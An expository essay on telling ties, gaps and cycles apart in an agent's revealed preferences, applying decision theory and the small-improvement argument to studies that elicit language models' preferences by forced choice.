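# Telling Missing Preferences from Ties and Cycles in an Agent's Choices

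## Ties, gaps and cycles, and why forced choice hides the difference

In decision theory and economics, a preference is an agent's evaluation of one option as better than another. The agent may be a person, an animal, a committee or a computer program. Researchers can't observe preferences directly, so they usually infer them from choices. They offer the agent pairs of options, record which option it takes from each pair, and try to assemble the results into a ranking. Psychologists have studied people this way for most of a century, and computer scientists now do the same with language models, the programs behind chatbots.

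The procedure assumes that the agent has a ranking, but sometimes it has only a partial one or none. An agent can value two options equally, have no ranking of them at all, or rank several options in a circle, with each above the next and the last above the first. In any of these cases, it will still choose when asked to pick, and its choice alone looks the same as one based on a firm preference.

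Mistaking a tie for a preference can lead a group to choose the worse option. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, imagines three people whose community must either plant trees or build a playground. Anna wants the trees, while Basel and Cora think the two projects equally good. If each must name one project, Basel and Cora may both write "playground", which then wins two to one, although the trees would have pleased Anna more and left no one else worse off. If the ballot had let them tick both boxes, the trees would have won.

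### The definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) follows the usual practice of starting from a single relation, weak preference. X ≽ Y means that X is at least as good as Y, by the agent's own ranking. For any pair one can ask whether X ≽ Y and also whether Y ≽ X, and the two answers together fix how the agent stands towards the pair:

- If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the agent has a strict preference for X, written X ≻ Y. The reverse gives Y ≻ X.
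- If both hold, the agent is indifferent. This is a tie, written X ~ Y.
- If neither holds, the options are incomparable for this agent. This is a gap. Economists often call it indecisiveness.

Ties and gaps are opposites in terms of weak preference, since an agent weakly prefers each option to the other in a tie and has no weak preference either way in a gap. They are alike only in that the agent strictly prefers neither option.

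The discussion below relies mainly on two conditions on the whole set of preferences. Completeness requires that for every pair of options X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Transitivity requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

A choice of holidays shows which condition each case breaks. Option A is a week at the seaside, and A+ is the same week with a boat trip, which the agent considers a small improvement, or sweetening. B is a week in the mountains, and B+ is that week with its own small extra. Suppose the agent cares about rest and adventure, and counts one holiday as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on both. A numerical example in Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, fits this case. With rest listed first, A scores (5, 0), A+ scores (6, 1) and B scores (0, 5). A+ beats A on both. B scores lower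 than A and A+ on rest but higher on adventure, so the agent ranks B neither above nor below either one.

Completeness fails here for two pairs, A and B, and A+ and B. Transitivity holds, as it always does under this kind of rule, because if X at least matches Y on both scores and Y at least matches Z on both, then X at least matches Z on both.

A cycle, by contrast, violates transitivity but not completeness. Suppose the agent holds A+ ≻ A, A ≻ B and B ≻ A+. It ranks every pair, so its preferences are complete. But transitivity requires A+ ≽ B, given A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, and the agent strictly prefers B to A+. Cycles can arise when a different feature decides each comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments. The first box is preferred to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the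 first for its blue ball, and nothing else favors one box over another.

A tie violates neither condition, and transitivity ensures that any improvement to one of the tied options decides the choice. Suppose A ~ B and A+ ≻ A. Then A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. Therefore A+ ≻ B. With a gap, as the scores above show, the boat trip may not decide the choice. This contrast is the basis of the small-improvement argument that some pairs are not ranked at all.

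Gaps also differ in how reflection would affect them. Some agents have not yet thought about the pair, and reflection would settle it in one particular way. For other agents, reflection could settle it in several ways, or could not settle it at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a possible example of a gap that reflection could not settle, a choice between the deaths of two acquaintances and the death of a friend.

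### What a forced choice records

In a forced-choice task, the agent must name exactly one option. In a free-choice task, it may also decline, defer, or say that it has no preference. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) is a large example of forced choice. It used a list of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The prompt ended with an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B".

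Suppose the agent replies with the letter for the seaside week. A strict preference for the seaside would produce that reply, but so might a tie or a gap, since the agent had to choose one option. The reply rules out only a strict preference for the mountains, and only if the agent never makes mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues allow for gaps in their theory, where an unranked pair appears as a missing link in the network of preferences, but their prompt has no reply that would record a gap.

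Defining preference as choice makes this problem disappear. Paul Samuelson proposed this in 1938 to rid economics of claims about what goes on in people's heads. On that definition, an agent that takes A when B is on offer has ranked A at least as high as B, so its choices can never reveal a gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not taken so radical a step. A weaker version survives in the belief that any preferences revealed by choices must be complete. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, describe this belief as commonly held in economics and argue that it is wrong, because an observer who sees enough of an agent's choices may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness.

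### Four patterns of choice

To see enough choices, an experimenter first has to offer each pair many times. Suppose the agent picks at random, with equal probability, when it has no strict preference, and never errs when it has one. Each state of mind then produces its own pattern of choice frequencies.

| The agent's preferences | A+ over A | A over B | A+ over B | Chance of a cycle, one trial per pair |
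|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie between A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap between B and both others | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/4 |
| True cycle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three-way tie | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/4 |

In the row for the three-way tie, the plus sign reflects only the experimenter's opinion. The agent does not care about the boat trip, so it does not prefer A+ to A.

The rows for the tie and the gap agree on A and B alone, where choices split half and half however often the experimenter repeats the question. They differ in the column for A+ over B. With a tie, the added boat trip makes the agent reliably choose A+, while with a gap the choices still split half and half. Ok and Tserenjigmid reach the same conclusion from a formal analysis. They write that when choices go both ways, it is somewhat arbitrary to declare the two options indifferent or incomparable. They resolve this with a criterion from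 Eliaz and Ok, which counts two options as tied only if every third option that beats one beats the other, and every third option that loses to one loses to the other. In the gap row, A and B fail this test because A+ reliably beats A but not B. An agent with complete and transitive preferences that chooses only among its best options could not produce that row, because it would have to be indifferent between B and A, and between B and A+, while ranking A+ above A.

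Ties that are not transitive could also produce the gap row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last, and a drinker who likes her coffee unsweetened. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but she can between the first and the last. Suppose we pick three cups so that she can tell the outer two apart but cannot tell either from the middle one. With the middle cup in the role of B, her choice frequencies will be 1 for the outer pair and 0.5 for each of the other two pairs. These frequencies are the same whether she has gaps in her preferences or has ties that are not transitive because she cannot taste small differences.

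### The one-in-four calculation

Many experiments present each pair only once and measure the agent's incoherence by how often its answers form a cycle. The last column of the table shows what goes wrong with this measure.

In each row, let p be the frequency of choosing A+ over A, q the frequency of choosing A over B, and r the frequency of choosing A+ over B. If the three choices are independent, they can form a cycle in two ways. The agent chooses A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+ with probability pq(1 − r), and makes the opposite three choices with probability (1 − p)(1 − q)r. For the gap, the first probability is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 and the second is zero, so the total probability of a cycle is 1/4. For the three-way tie, each probability is 1/8, so the total is also 1/4.

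So an agent whose preferences are transitive but have one gap will make cyclic choices in one session out of four, even though its preferences contain no cycle. In the other three sessions, its choices misleadingly form a strict ranking, with B last in one, in the middle in another and first in the third. A group in which a quarter of the members have cyclic preferences and the rest have strict rankings would show the same overall rate of cyclic choices as a group made up entirely of agents with gaps.

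Adding options does little to help distinguish an agent with gaps from an indifferent one. Suppose we add B+, which the agent prefers to B, and the agent has no ranking between any seaside week and any mountain week. Each of the four possible sets of three options contains one sure choice and two coin tosses, so each has a one-in-four chance of forming a circle, and the expected number of circles is one. The expected number is also one for an agent indifferent among all four holidays. Both agents produce no circles with probability 3/8, one with probability 1/4, and two with probability 3/8. These probabilities match because swapping the names A and A+ throughout a set of answers cannot change the number of circles, so it makes no difference to the distribution whether A+ beats A every time or half the time. The same is true of B and B+. With three versions of each holiday, the expected counts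 differ only slightly, at 4.5 for the agent with gaps and 5 for the indifferent one.

Statisticians have long compared such counts with what chance would give. The R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, a help page for the statistical software R, describes a test of this kind and illustrates it with data that Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published in 1940, on a dog choosing between six foods two at a time. The dog took meat over pear, pear over apple, and apple over meat. Its fifteen choices contain five such circles among the twenty possible sets of three foods. The maximum with six options is eight, so the dog scores 1 − 5/8 = 0.375 on Kendall's coefficient of consistency, where 1 means no circles at all. The help page calls this moderate consistency, yet tossing a coin for every pair would also produce five circles on average. The count is consistent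 with a dog that was indifferent to food, one that had firm preferences within some kinds of food but none across kinds, or one whose preferences really were cyclic.

Language models' forced choices also form cycles, and these cycles have more possible causes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes them to several rankings within one model, each consistent on its own.

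Recording the direction of each circle gives more information than just counting the circles. With a gap, every circle runs the same way, with A+ chosen over A, A over B, and B over A+. With a three-way tie, circles run in both directions equally often. Tests on choice frequencies use this kind of information, but they need repeated trials.

A low count of cycles is also more informative than a high one. Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and found that the chance of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models. If those models chose by coin toss whenever they had no preference, a quarter of the sets with the gap pattern would have formed cycles, so at most about 4% of all the sets could have had that pattern. The paper also uses a model's decisiveness, meaning how confidently and consistently it favours one outcome of a pair, as a proxy for completeness. This seems to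 measure the wrong thing, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies completeness by the paper's own definition but would get the lowest possible decisiveness score.

### When the agent does not toss a coin

The 4% figure, like the rest of the table, depends on the agent picking at random when it has a tie or a gap. The definitions of a tie and a gap don't require this. They require only that the agent's preferences don't determine its choice, which means that something else does.

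That something may be the order of the options. Suppose the agent with the gap chooses whichever option comes first when it has no preference. The experimenter prints the three questions as "A+ or A", "A or B" and "B or A+". The agent chooses A+ in the first question because it prefers it, then A and B in the other two because they come first. It does this in every trial, so the frequencies are 1, 1 and 0, which is the row for a true cycle. If the experimenter prints the last question as "A+ or B" instead, the frequencies are 1, 1 and 1, and the agent appears to have a strict ranking with B at the bottom.

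Language models tend to choose by position, often strongly. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which a model chose between two texts. In one run, GPT-3.5 took the second of two film summaries nine times in ten, and in another, Llama 3.1 70B took the first text 92% of the time. Across the runs, position decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which tries to infer from choices how much a model would pay for a feature, found that the small model Llama 3.2 3B always took the first option, whatever it contained. GPT-4o showed little or no such habit in the same task.

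Experimenters usually respond by showing each pair in both orders and averaging. An agent that always takes the first option then scores 0.5 on every pair, the score expected from random choice. Interpretations of this score differ. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* treats such a model's choices as showing a rule about position and no preference over features. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* warns that a strong position habit can mask a preference that the model does have. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as a model's way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows no other.

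Their main evidence is that a random utility model, in which each outcome has a score plus random noise and the higher total wins, predicts held-out choices much better after averaging over both orders. This supports the idea that the agent has no strong preference in pairs decided by position. It can't show that those pairs are ties, because this type of model places every outcome on one scale and so can't represent a gap.

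Averaging doesn't help when an agent settles unranked pairs by a fixed rule about their content. If the agent with the gap always chooses the mountains when in doubt, the frequencies are 1, 0 and 0 in either order of presentation, and its choices match those of someone who strictly prefers B to A+ and A+ to A. Less rigid rules can also make choices hard to interpret. Ok and Tserenjigmid consider an agent that picks x over y 99 times in 100. It could be indifferent but have a tie-breaking habit that heavily favours x. They find it more plausible that the agent prefers x and sometimes errs or changes its mood, but both explanations fit the definition of indifference-driven choice they are testing, which depends only on whether an option is ever chosen.

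Changing the options gives better evidence than repeating or reordering the question. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" in both orders. When they offered $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and when they offered $1,000 it took the car. So GPT-4o was not just answering "A" regardless of the options. They conclude that it was indifferent at $3,000. But an agent with a gap between the money and the car would also take the money at $10,000, as long as the gap was not too wide. Offering $3,100 would be a better test, because GPT-4o should take the money in both orders if $3,000 and the car were tied, but could still answer "A" if there was a gap.

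## The view that there is one ranking, with ties and noise

The simplest explanation of inconsistent choices is that the agent has one complete ranking and doesn't always follow it. People misread questions, get bored, and their moods change. On this view, someone who picks the seaside on Monday and the mountains on Tuesday values the two about equally, and something small tipped the choice each day. She has ties and near-ties but no missing preferences, and any cycle in her choices is a mistake.

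This view has several advantages. A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, and one score per outcome is enough to predict the choice in every pair, including pairs that nobody has asked about. Researchers can test those predictions. Every forced choice also counts as evidence, since even an answer that contradicts an earlier one moves the two estimated scores closer together. A researcher who allows for gaps in the ranking must also decide which pairs are unranked, which forced choices don't directly record.

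### Scores with noise

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the classic model of this kind in 1927. Each option has a score that varies from moment to moment around an average, following a bell curve, and the agent takes whichever option scores higher at the moment of choice. If the scores of x and y vary independently, with means μ(x) and μ(y) and variances σ²(x) and σ²(y), then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

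where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Equal means give a probability of one half, and a wide difference in means gives a probability near 0 or 1.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model in 1952 that is easier to calculate with. Each option has a fixed score s, and

P(x over y) = e^s(x) / (e^s(x) + e^s(y))

The odds of choosing x over y are e raised to the difference between their scores. This is also a random utility model, but the noise has a slightly different bell-shaped distribution.

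Suppose the agent takes A+ over A in 60% of trials, which is odds of 3 to 2, and A over B in two thirds of trials, which is odds of 2 to 1. If we set B's score at 0 in the Bradley–Terry model, A scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and A+ scores ln 3, or about 1.10. The odds multiply, so the model predicts that the agent will take A+ over B, a pair we haven't tested, at 3 to 1, or 75% of the time. Thurstone's model with equal variances predicts 75.3% from the same data. The two models usually agree this closely, and researchers tend to pick whichever is more convenient.

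This agent has a single ranking, with A+ above A and A above B, yet its choices often form a cycle. With one trial per pair, it chooses A+ over A, A over B and B over A+ with probability 0.6 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 0.1. It makes the opposite three choices with probability 0.4 × 1/3 × 3/4, also 0.1, so on average one session in five contains a cycle. In a Bradley–Terry model, the two directions are equally likely for any three options, because the odds of choosing the first over the third equal the odds of choosing the first over the second times the odds of choosing the second over the third. An agent with a gap between B and both seaside weeks produces cycles in one direction only, so a large surplus of cycles in one direction would count against this model.

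Sweetening provides another test. If A and B are tied, they have the same score, so A+ must beat B exactly as often as it beats A. Noise can blur the effect of the boat trip, but only equally in both comparisons. The agent with the gap breaks this rule because it chooses A+ over A every time but chooses each option half the time in the other two pairs. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those frequencies by maximum likelihood puts B midway between A and A+. It then predicts 0.82 for A+ over A, 0.32 for A over B and 0.68 for A+ over B, which is wrong by 18 percentage points on every pair.

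### Differences too small to notice

The defender of a single ranking has a reply to this pattern that doesn't involve noise. The coffee drinker who can't taste one grain of sugar has ties that are not transitive, and R. Duncan Luce described the structure of such preferences in 1956 under the name of semiorders. Each option has a fixed score u, and the agent notices a difference only when it exceeds a threshold δ:

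- x ≻ y if u(x) − u(y) > δ
- x ~ y if the two scores differ by δ or less

For every pair of options, the agent either strictly prefers one or is indifferent, so its preferences are complete. Strict preference is transitive, because two noticeable differences in the same direction add up to a larger one. Ties are not transitive, but the agent still has only one underlying scale.

Suppose the threshold is 1, and A scores 10, B scores 10.6 and A+ scores 11.2. The agent prefers A+ to A, since they differ by 1.2, but it can't tell either of them from B, which lies within 1 of both. As with the cups of coffee, if the agent tossed a coin between options it can't tell apart, it would choose each option as often as the agent with the gap does.

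A threshold predicts that a small sweetening may fail to decide the choice but that a large enough one will succeed. If A and B are tied, B scores at most δ more than A. Any sweetening worth more than 2δ then lifts A+ more than δ above B, so the agent must choose A+. In the example, raising A+ to 12.1 would be enough for any B tied with A.

The experimenter can't see δ, but can tell from the agent's choices when a sweetening exceeds it. If the agent reliably takes A+ over A, the boat trip is worth more than δ. If the agent also reliably takes A++, which adds a second extra, over A+, the two extras together are worth more than 2δ, so B can't be tied with both A and A++. A gap, however, can remain after both extras are added. For example, the holidaymaker who ranks options only when one at least matches the other on both scores still has no ranking between A++, which scores 7 on rest and 2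 on adventure, and B, which scores 0 and 5.

This complicates the test that would offer GPT-4o $3,100 instead of $3,000 against the car. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders, there might be a gap, or $100 might be below the threshold. To rule out a single threshold, the experimenter would first check that GPT-4o takes $3,100 over $3,000 and $3,200 over $3,100, as it presumably would. If it then answered by position both between the car and $3,000 and between the car and $3,200, one scale with one threshold could not explain its answers.

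A defender could reply that $100 is easy to notice when both options are sums of money and hard to notice when one is a car. This is plausible, but it makes the threshold depend on the pair. If thresholds for unlike options can be as wide as needed, it is hard to say how a tie with a very wide threshold differs from a gap.

### Fitting one ranking to language models

Mazeika and colleagues applied Thurstone's model to their list of 500 outcomes. For most experiments, they gave the language model each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, the usual setting for randomness in its output. They did this with the outcomes in both orders and pooled the answers. They then estimated a separate mean and variance for every outcome. The separate variances make Thurstone's model flexible, but they also mean that an outcome with a very noisy score can look like a gap in the preferences. Asking about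 every pair would have taken a great many prompts, so they used an algorithm that mostly picked pairs whose estimated means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.

To test the fit, they checked whether the estimated scores predicted the winner in pairs held out of the estimation. The predictions were more accurate for larger language models. GPT-4o's ranking also stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors or changed the wording. In another test they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models gave the option with their highest estimated score more than 60% of the time. This result especially helps the case for a single ranking, because the scores predicted answers to a different kind of question.

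Pooling the two orders can hide a preference that is weaker than the position habit. Suppose a model answers "A" with probability 99.9% when x comes first and 99% when y comes first. All twenty answers will usually be "A", which pooling turns into an even split and records as a tie. But the odds of choosing the first option are about ten times higher when that option is x. After cancelling out the position habit, the odds favour x by √(999/99), or about 3.2 to 1, which is a 76% preference for x.

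Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoid this loss by averaging the logarithms of the odds over both orders, which they can do because they read the probabilities directly from models whose internal workings are public. They also give a theoretical reason for using random utility models. A language model computes a score for every possible next token, roughly a word or part of a word, and converts the scores into probabilities with the same formula that Bradley and Terry used. When the reply is a single letter, a random utility model describes exactly how the program draws its answer. However, the scores belong to the letters "A" and "B" in one prompt, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the seaside week keeps the same score from one prompt to the next.

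Their experiment offered twelve language models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. They estimated a ranking from the pairs in which neither portfolio was better on both counts. Someone who ranked portfolios the way the holidaymaker ranks holidays, refusing to trade return against risk, would have a gap in every one of these pairs. Buchanan and Foster fitted a formula with a constant rate of exchange between return and risk. For the seven models with public internals, it accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the position-corrected score differences. This is strong evidence for one scale, at least for portfolios described by two numbers.

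The order of the portfolios was more stable than the strength of preference between them. In a separate test of transitivity, 86% to 100% of each model's scorable triples were consistent, with Claude 4.5 Haiku lowest. But when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the originals, the odds between the original two often shifted, which shouldn't happen if each portfolio has a fixed score. On their index for this test, Gemma 4 scored 0.122, which corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, a change of 17%. Measures of how strongly a model prefers one option are therefore less reliable than measures of which option it prefers.

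### Cycles, capability and position

A model's ranking of hypothetical outcomes might reflect little more than how it answers questionnaires, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made models do what they chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers in three forced-choice experiments. In one, a model chose between two questions and then answered the one it chose. The questions came from a set of 200, most of them from Quora. In another, it chose between two job tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work assignments, and began work on the chosen task. In the third, it chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task.

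Wang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for position. They defined preference strength as the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from 0.5, after removing the effect of position. They defined cycle probability as the share of triples in which the actual choices formed a cycle, with position effects left in. They compared both measures with each AI model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests.

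On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67) and stronger preferences (correlation 0.51). On the job tasks, the correlation between capability and preference strength was 0.55. The choice of capability index made little difference to the direction of these trends. With six other measures of capability, the correlation between capability and cycles on the questions ranged from −0.64 to −0.82.

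Position habits were large, however. On the job tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of about 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis of cycles without the models whose position habit was strong enough to decide at least about 76% of choices between equally good options. On the questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models. This was still statistically significant, but the rank correlation, −0.43, was not. On the job tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was −0.25 (p = 0.42), which is no real evidence of a trend. The strength measure needs no such correction because it already excludes position.

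Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models. They argue that it shouldn't matter whether cycles come from position bias or from inconsistent values, since the model is incoherent either way. This is fair as a description of the choices, but it doesn't follow that the preferences are cyclic. The experimenters randomised the positions, so a model that always took the first of two tied options would in effect choose at random within each pair. It would produce cycles at the one-in-four rate even though its ties are coherent. The higher cycle rates of weaker models may therefore show only that position decides more of their choices.

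### What the fitted rankings predict

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) put the view to a harder test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the procedure of Mazeika and colleagues with seven language models and four kinds of outcome, which gave 28 rankings. The outcomes were lives saved among followers of different religions, among animal species and among nationalities, and political policies. For each kind of outcome, they held out 5% of the pairs, between 459 and 701. The fitted rankings predicted the choices in those pairs with an average accuracy of 0.944, ranging from 0.889 to 1.000.

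These figures are impressive, though some of the pairs were easy. The outcomes about lives came in different quantities, such as one, two or sixty animals saved, and the fitted scores almost always rose with the number. Ranking these outcomes by number alone would therefore predict many of the choices correctly. The policies had no quantities, and they had the lowest average accuracy, at 0.921. Zhou and Ackerman also set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give essentially the same answer each time. The noise in their fitted rankings therefore reflects the models' tendency to favor options by position, and whatever else a single ranking fails to capture, rather than variation in answers to the same question.

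They then tested whether a model would work harder for outcomes it ranked highly. The models entered a competition by writing essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. In the prompt, they promised each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of its own ranking. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the promise. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

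The models could write better when prompted to. Entries written with a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of the time, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes don't show that those outcomes motivate a model in other settings. They did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost. Their result limits what a good fit can establish in the dispute about ties and gaps, because one ranking can summarise a model's answers to preference questions very well without predicting what the model will do when one of the outcomes is at stake.

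### Is an even split a tie?

The main objection to this way of measuring preferences is that it treats decisiveness as completeness. Mazeika and colleagues use average confidence as a proxy for completeness, but ties lower average confidence, and complete preferences can include ties. The fitted scores can't show which even splits are ties and which are missing preferences, because the researcher chose a model that doesn't allow for missing preferences and so assumed that every even split was a tie.

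Buchanan and Foster use "completeness" in a different sense. Their "completeness index" is the probability that a language model replies with one of the permitted letters. Ten of their twelve models scored above 0.96, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758. A model with a missing preference between two portfolios would still score 1 if it always named a permitted letter. Zhou and Ackerman instead count an unusable reply as half a vote for each option. Declining to choose is about the only way a model could reveal a missing preference in a forced-choice task, but the first study would count that reply as incompleteness and the second would count it as evidence for a tie.

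Defenders can answer that they never relied on confidence alone. Mazeika and colleagues concede that confident preferences might still be arranged at random, so they also count cycles and test whether a single ranking predicts held-out choices. Defenders can also use confidence to limit how many pairs could be unranked. If a model chooses at random in unranked pairs, no ranking can predict those choices better than half the time. An average accuracy of 94.4% would then mean that the model chose at random in at most about 11% of the test pairs, including ties, provided that the test includes unranked pairs. The limit fails if the model settles unranked pairs by a fixed rule about their content, since a fitted ranking could learn the rule.

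The portfolio experiment also gives defenders some support for reading position-driven answers as ties. Buchanan and Foster offered each model two identical portfolios, a clear case of a tie. They scored the answers on an index that is 1 when both letters are equally likely and 0 when the model always gives the same letter. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. So language models do tend to answer by position when two options are equally good, as Mazeika and colleagues supposed. But this doesn't show that they answer by position only when options are tied. A model with no ranking between a car and $3,000 might do the same.

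The defenders' best remaining argument is simplicity. If one scale predicts the choices, a gap is an extra assumption that explains nothing further, and anyone who believes in gaps should produce choices that one scale can't fit. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* offers one such challenge, with several rankings in place of one. The demand is reasonable, and under the models above, it would be met if two noticeable improvements to one option together still failed to decide the choice against another. The outcomes in Zhou and Ackerman would suit such a test, because a researcher can improve an outcome by raising the number of lives saved. If one scale is enough, the effect of each increase on choices within a species should predict its effect on choices between species.

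## The view that some pairs are not ranked at all

If an agent values two options equally, any improvement to one of them should settle the choice. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued that for many pairs it doesn't, and that the agent has no ranking of the two options rather than a noisy one. Their argument starts with a thought experiment in which we imagine a hard choice and then change it slightly.

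### The small-improvement argument

Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, discusses a common example, the choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. A student who could succeed at either might prefer neither. Suppose the law firm offers her another $1,000 a year. She prefers the better-paid law career to the original one, but she may still not prefer it to the clarinet. If so, the original two careers were not tied for her, because the extra money would have broken a tie.

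Ronald de Sousa introduced the argument in 1974. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh quotes de Sousa's example of a woman who can't decide between her virtue and $1,000, and still can't decide when the offer rises to $1,500. Joseph Raz later restated the argument in terms of rational judgements instead of preferences. The extra $1,000 of salary comes from *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), where Chang compares a lawyer with a philosopher and calls this argument the strongest existing one for incomparability.

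Let A be the law career, A+ the law career with the raise, and B the clarinet. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent prefers neither A nor B to the other.
2. The agent prefers A+ to A.
3. The agent does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If an agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, it prefers X to Z.

Suppose the agent were indifferent between A and B. It would then prefer A+ to B, by premises 2 and 4, which contradicts premise 3. So the agent isn't indifferent, and it has no strict preference either, by premise 1. It therefore has a gap between A and B, which means its preferences are incomplete.

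Raleigh calls premise 4 "P.I. transitivity", for "preferred-indifferent". It follows from the transitivity of weak preference, but some versions of the argument appear not to need it. Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter, for example, assume that A equals B and then replace one with the other, as in algebra. Raleigh answers that two tied options are still different options, so assuming that either can replace the other in every comparison amounts to assuming premise 4.

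His main objection is that the argument can be reversed. If we keep the first three premises but assume completeness instead of premise 4, the agent must be indifferent between A and B, since it prefers neither, and so premise 4 is false. The three judgements about careers show only that completeness and transitivity can't both hold. Anyone who concludes that completeness fails needs a separate reason to trust transitivity more. Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is more trustworthy, and he quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. But he thinks the small-improvement argument adds nothing to the case against completeness.

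Raleigh is right about the logic, but an experiment could still favour one conclusion over the other. Two noticeable raises together would exceed a single threshold but might not close a gap.

Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza objected in 2010 that the reasons for accepting the small-improvement argument's premises conflict, so they don't support the premises taken together. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) accepts that this objection needs an answer and replies that changing one of the premises removes the conflict.

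Defenders have also looked for better examples. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, imagine someone who can save either her mother from a flood or her father from an avalanche. The government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims. She would rather have the counselling than not, yet it doesn't persuade her to save her father. But she may be refusing to let something so minor decide a matter of life and death. Their other example avoids this problem. Someone with no preference between bowling and a picnic learns that the tram to the picnic now costs ten cents more, and still has no preference. But the change may be too small to care about.

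Bales and colleagues also argue, without relying on examples, that no person could rank all possible outcomes, because there are infinitely many of them and a human mind can do only finitely many computations. This doesn't seem to follow, since a short formula can rank infinitely many options, as the constant rate of exchange between return and risk did for investment portfolios. The argument does make it unlikely that people have worked out a ranking of everything, but it leaves open whether they would find one if they thought about it.

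### Perhaps the agent doesn't know its own ranking

Donald Regan has argued that a rational person facing two such careers should conclude only that she doesn't know which is better or whether they are equally good. On this view, anyone who accepts premise 1 mistakes ignorance for a missing preference.

Chang replies with a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. You have tasted both, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea, but not than the coffee. You seem to know everything relevant, and you are the authority on what tastes better to you. The sceptic would have to say that the coffee might taste better to you and you would be unable to find out. Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the memory of the coffee fades while you drink the tea, so she offers a variation with two dresses that you can see side by side.

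A sceptic can accept the point about drinks and still maintain that we just don't know how two careers compare. For these harder cases, Chang imagines an appointments committee that has studied two philosophers' work at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The members have plenty of evidence, and they believe it positively supports the judgement that neither is better. If this is a mistake, the sceptic needs to explain why careful people would keep making it.

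Ignorance by itself also doesn't explain why a small improvement fails to decide the choice. Suppose the student values the law career at 5 and thinks the clarinet is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Her best estimate of both is 5, so she has no preference. A raise worth 0.1 lifts the law career to 5.1, and if she goes by her best estimates, she should now choose law. To remain undecided, she would also have to lack a best estimate, and then she would have something very like a gap, though in her beliefs about what is better.

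### Several utility functions

Even if some pairs are unranked, a theory that only identified those pairs would not be much use. A single utility function can't represent a missing ranking, so economists have used several at once.

Aumann's paper of 1962 kept the other standard axioms and dropped completeness. He showed that a single utility function could still carry some of the information, since a preferred option always had the higher utility, but a higher utility no longer implied a preference. In 1986 Truman Bewley proposed that an agent facing uncertainty might have one utility function and several probability distributions, and prefer an option only if its expected utility was higher under all of them. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that preferences over lotteries that satisfy the usual axioms apart from completeness correspond to a set U of utility functions:

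X ≽ Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every u in U

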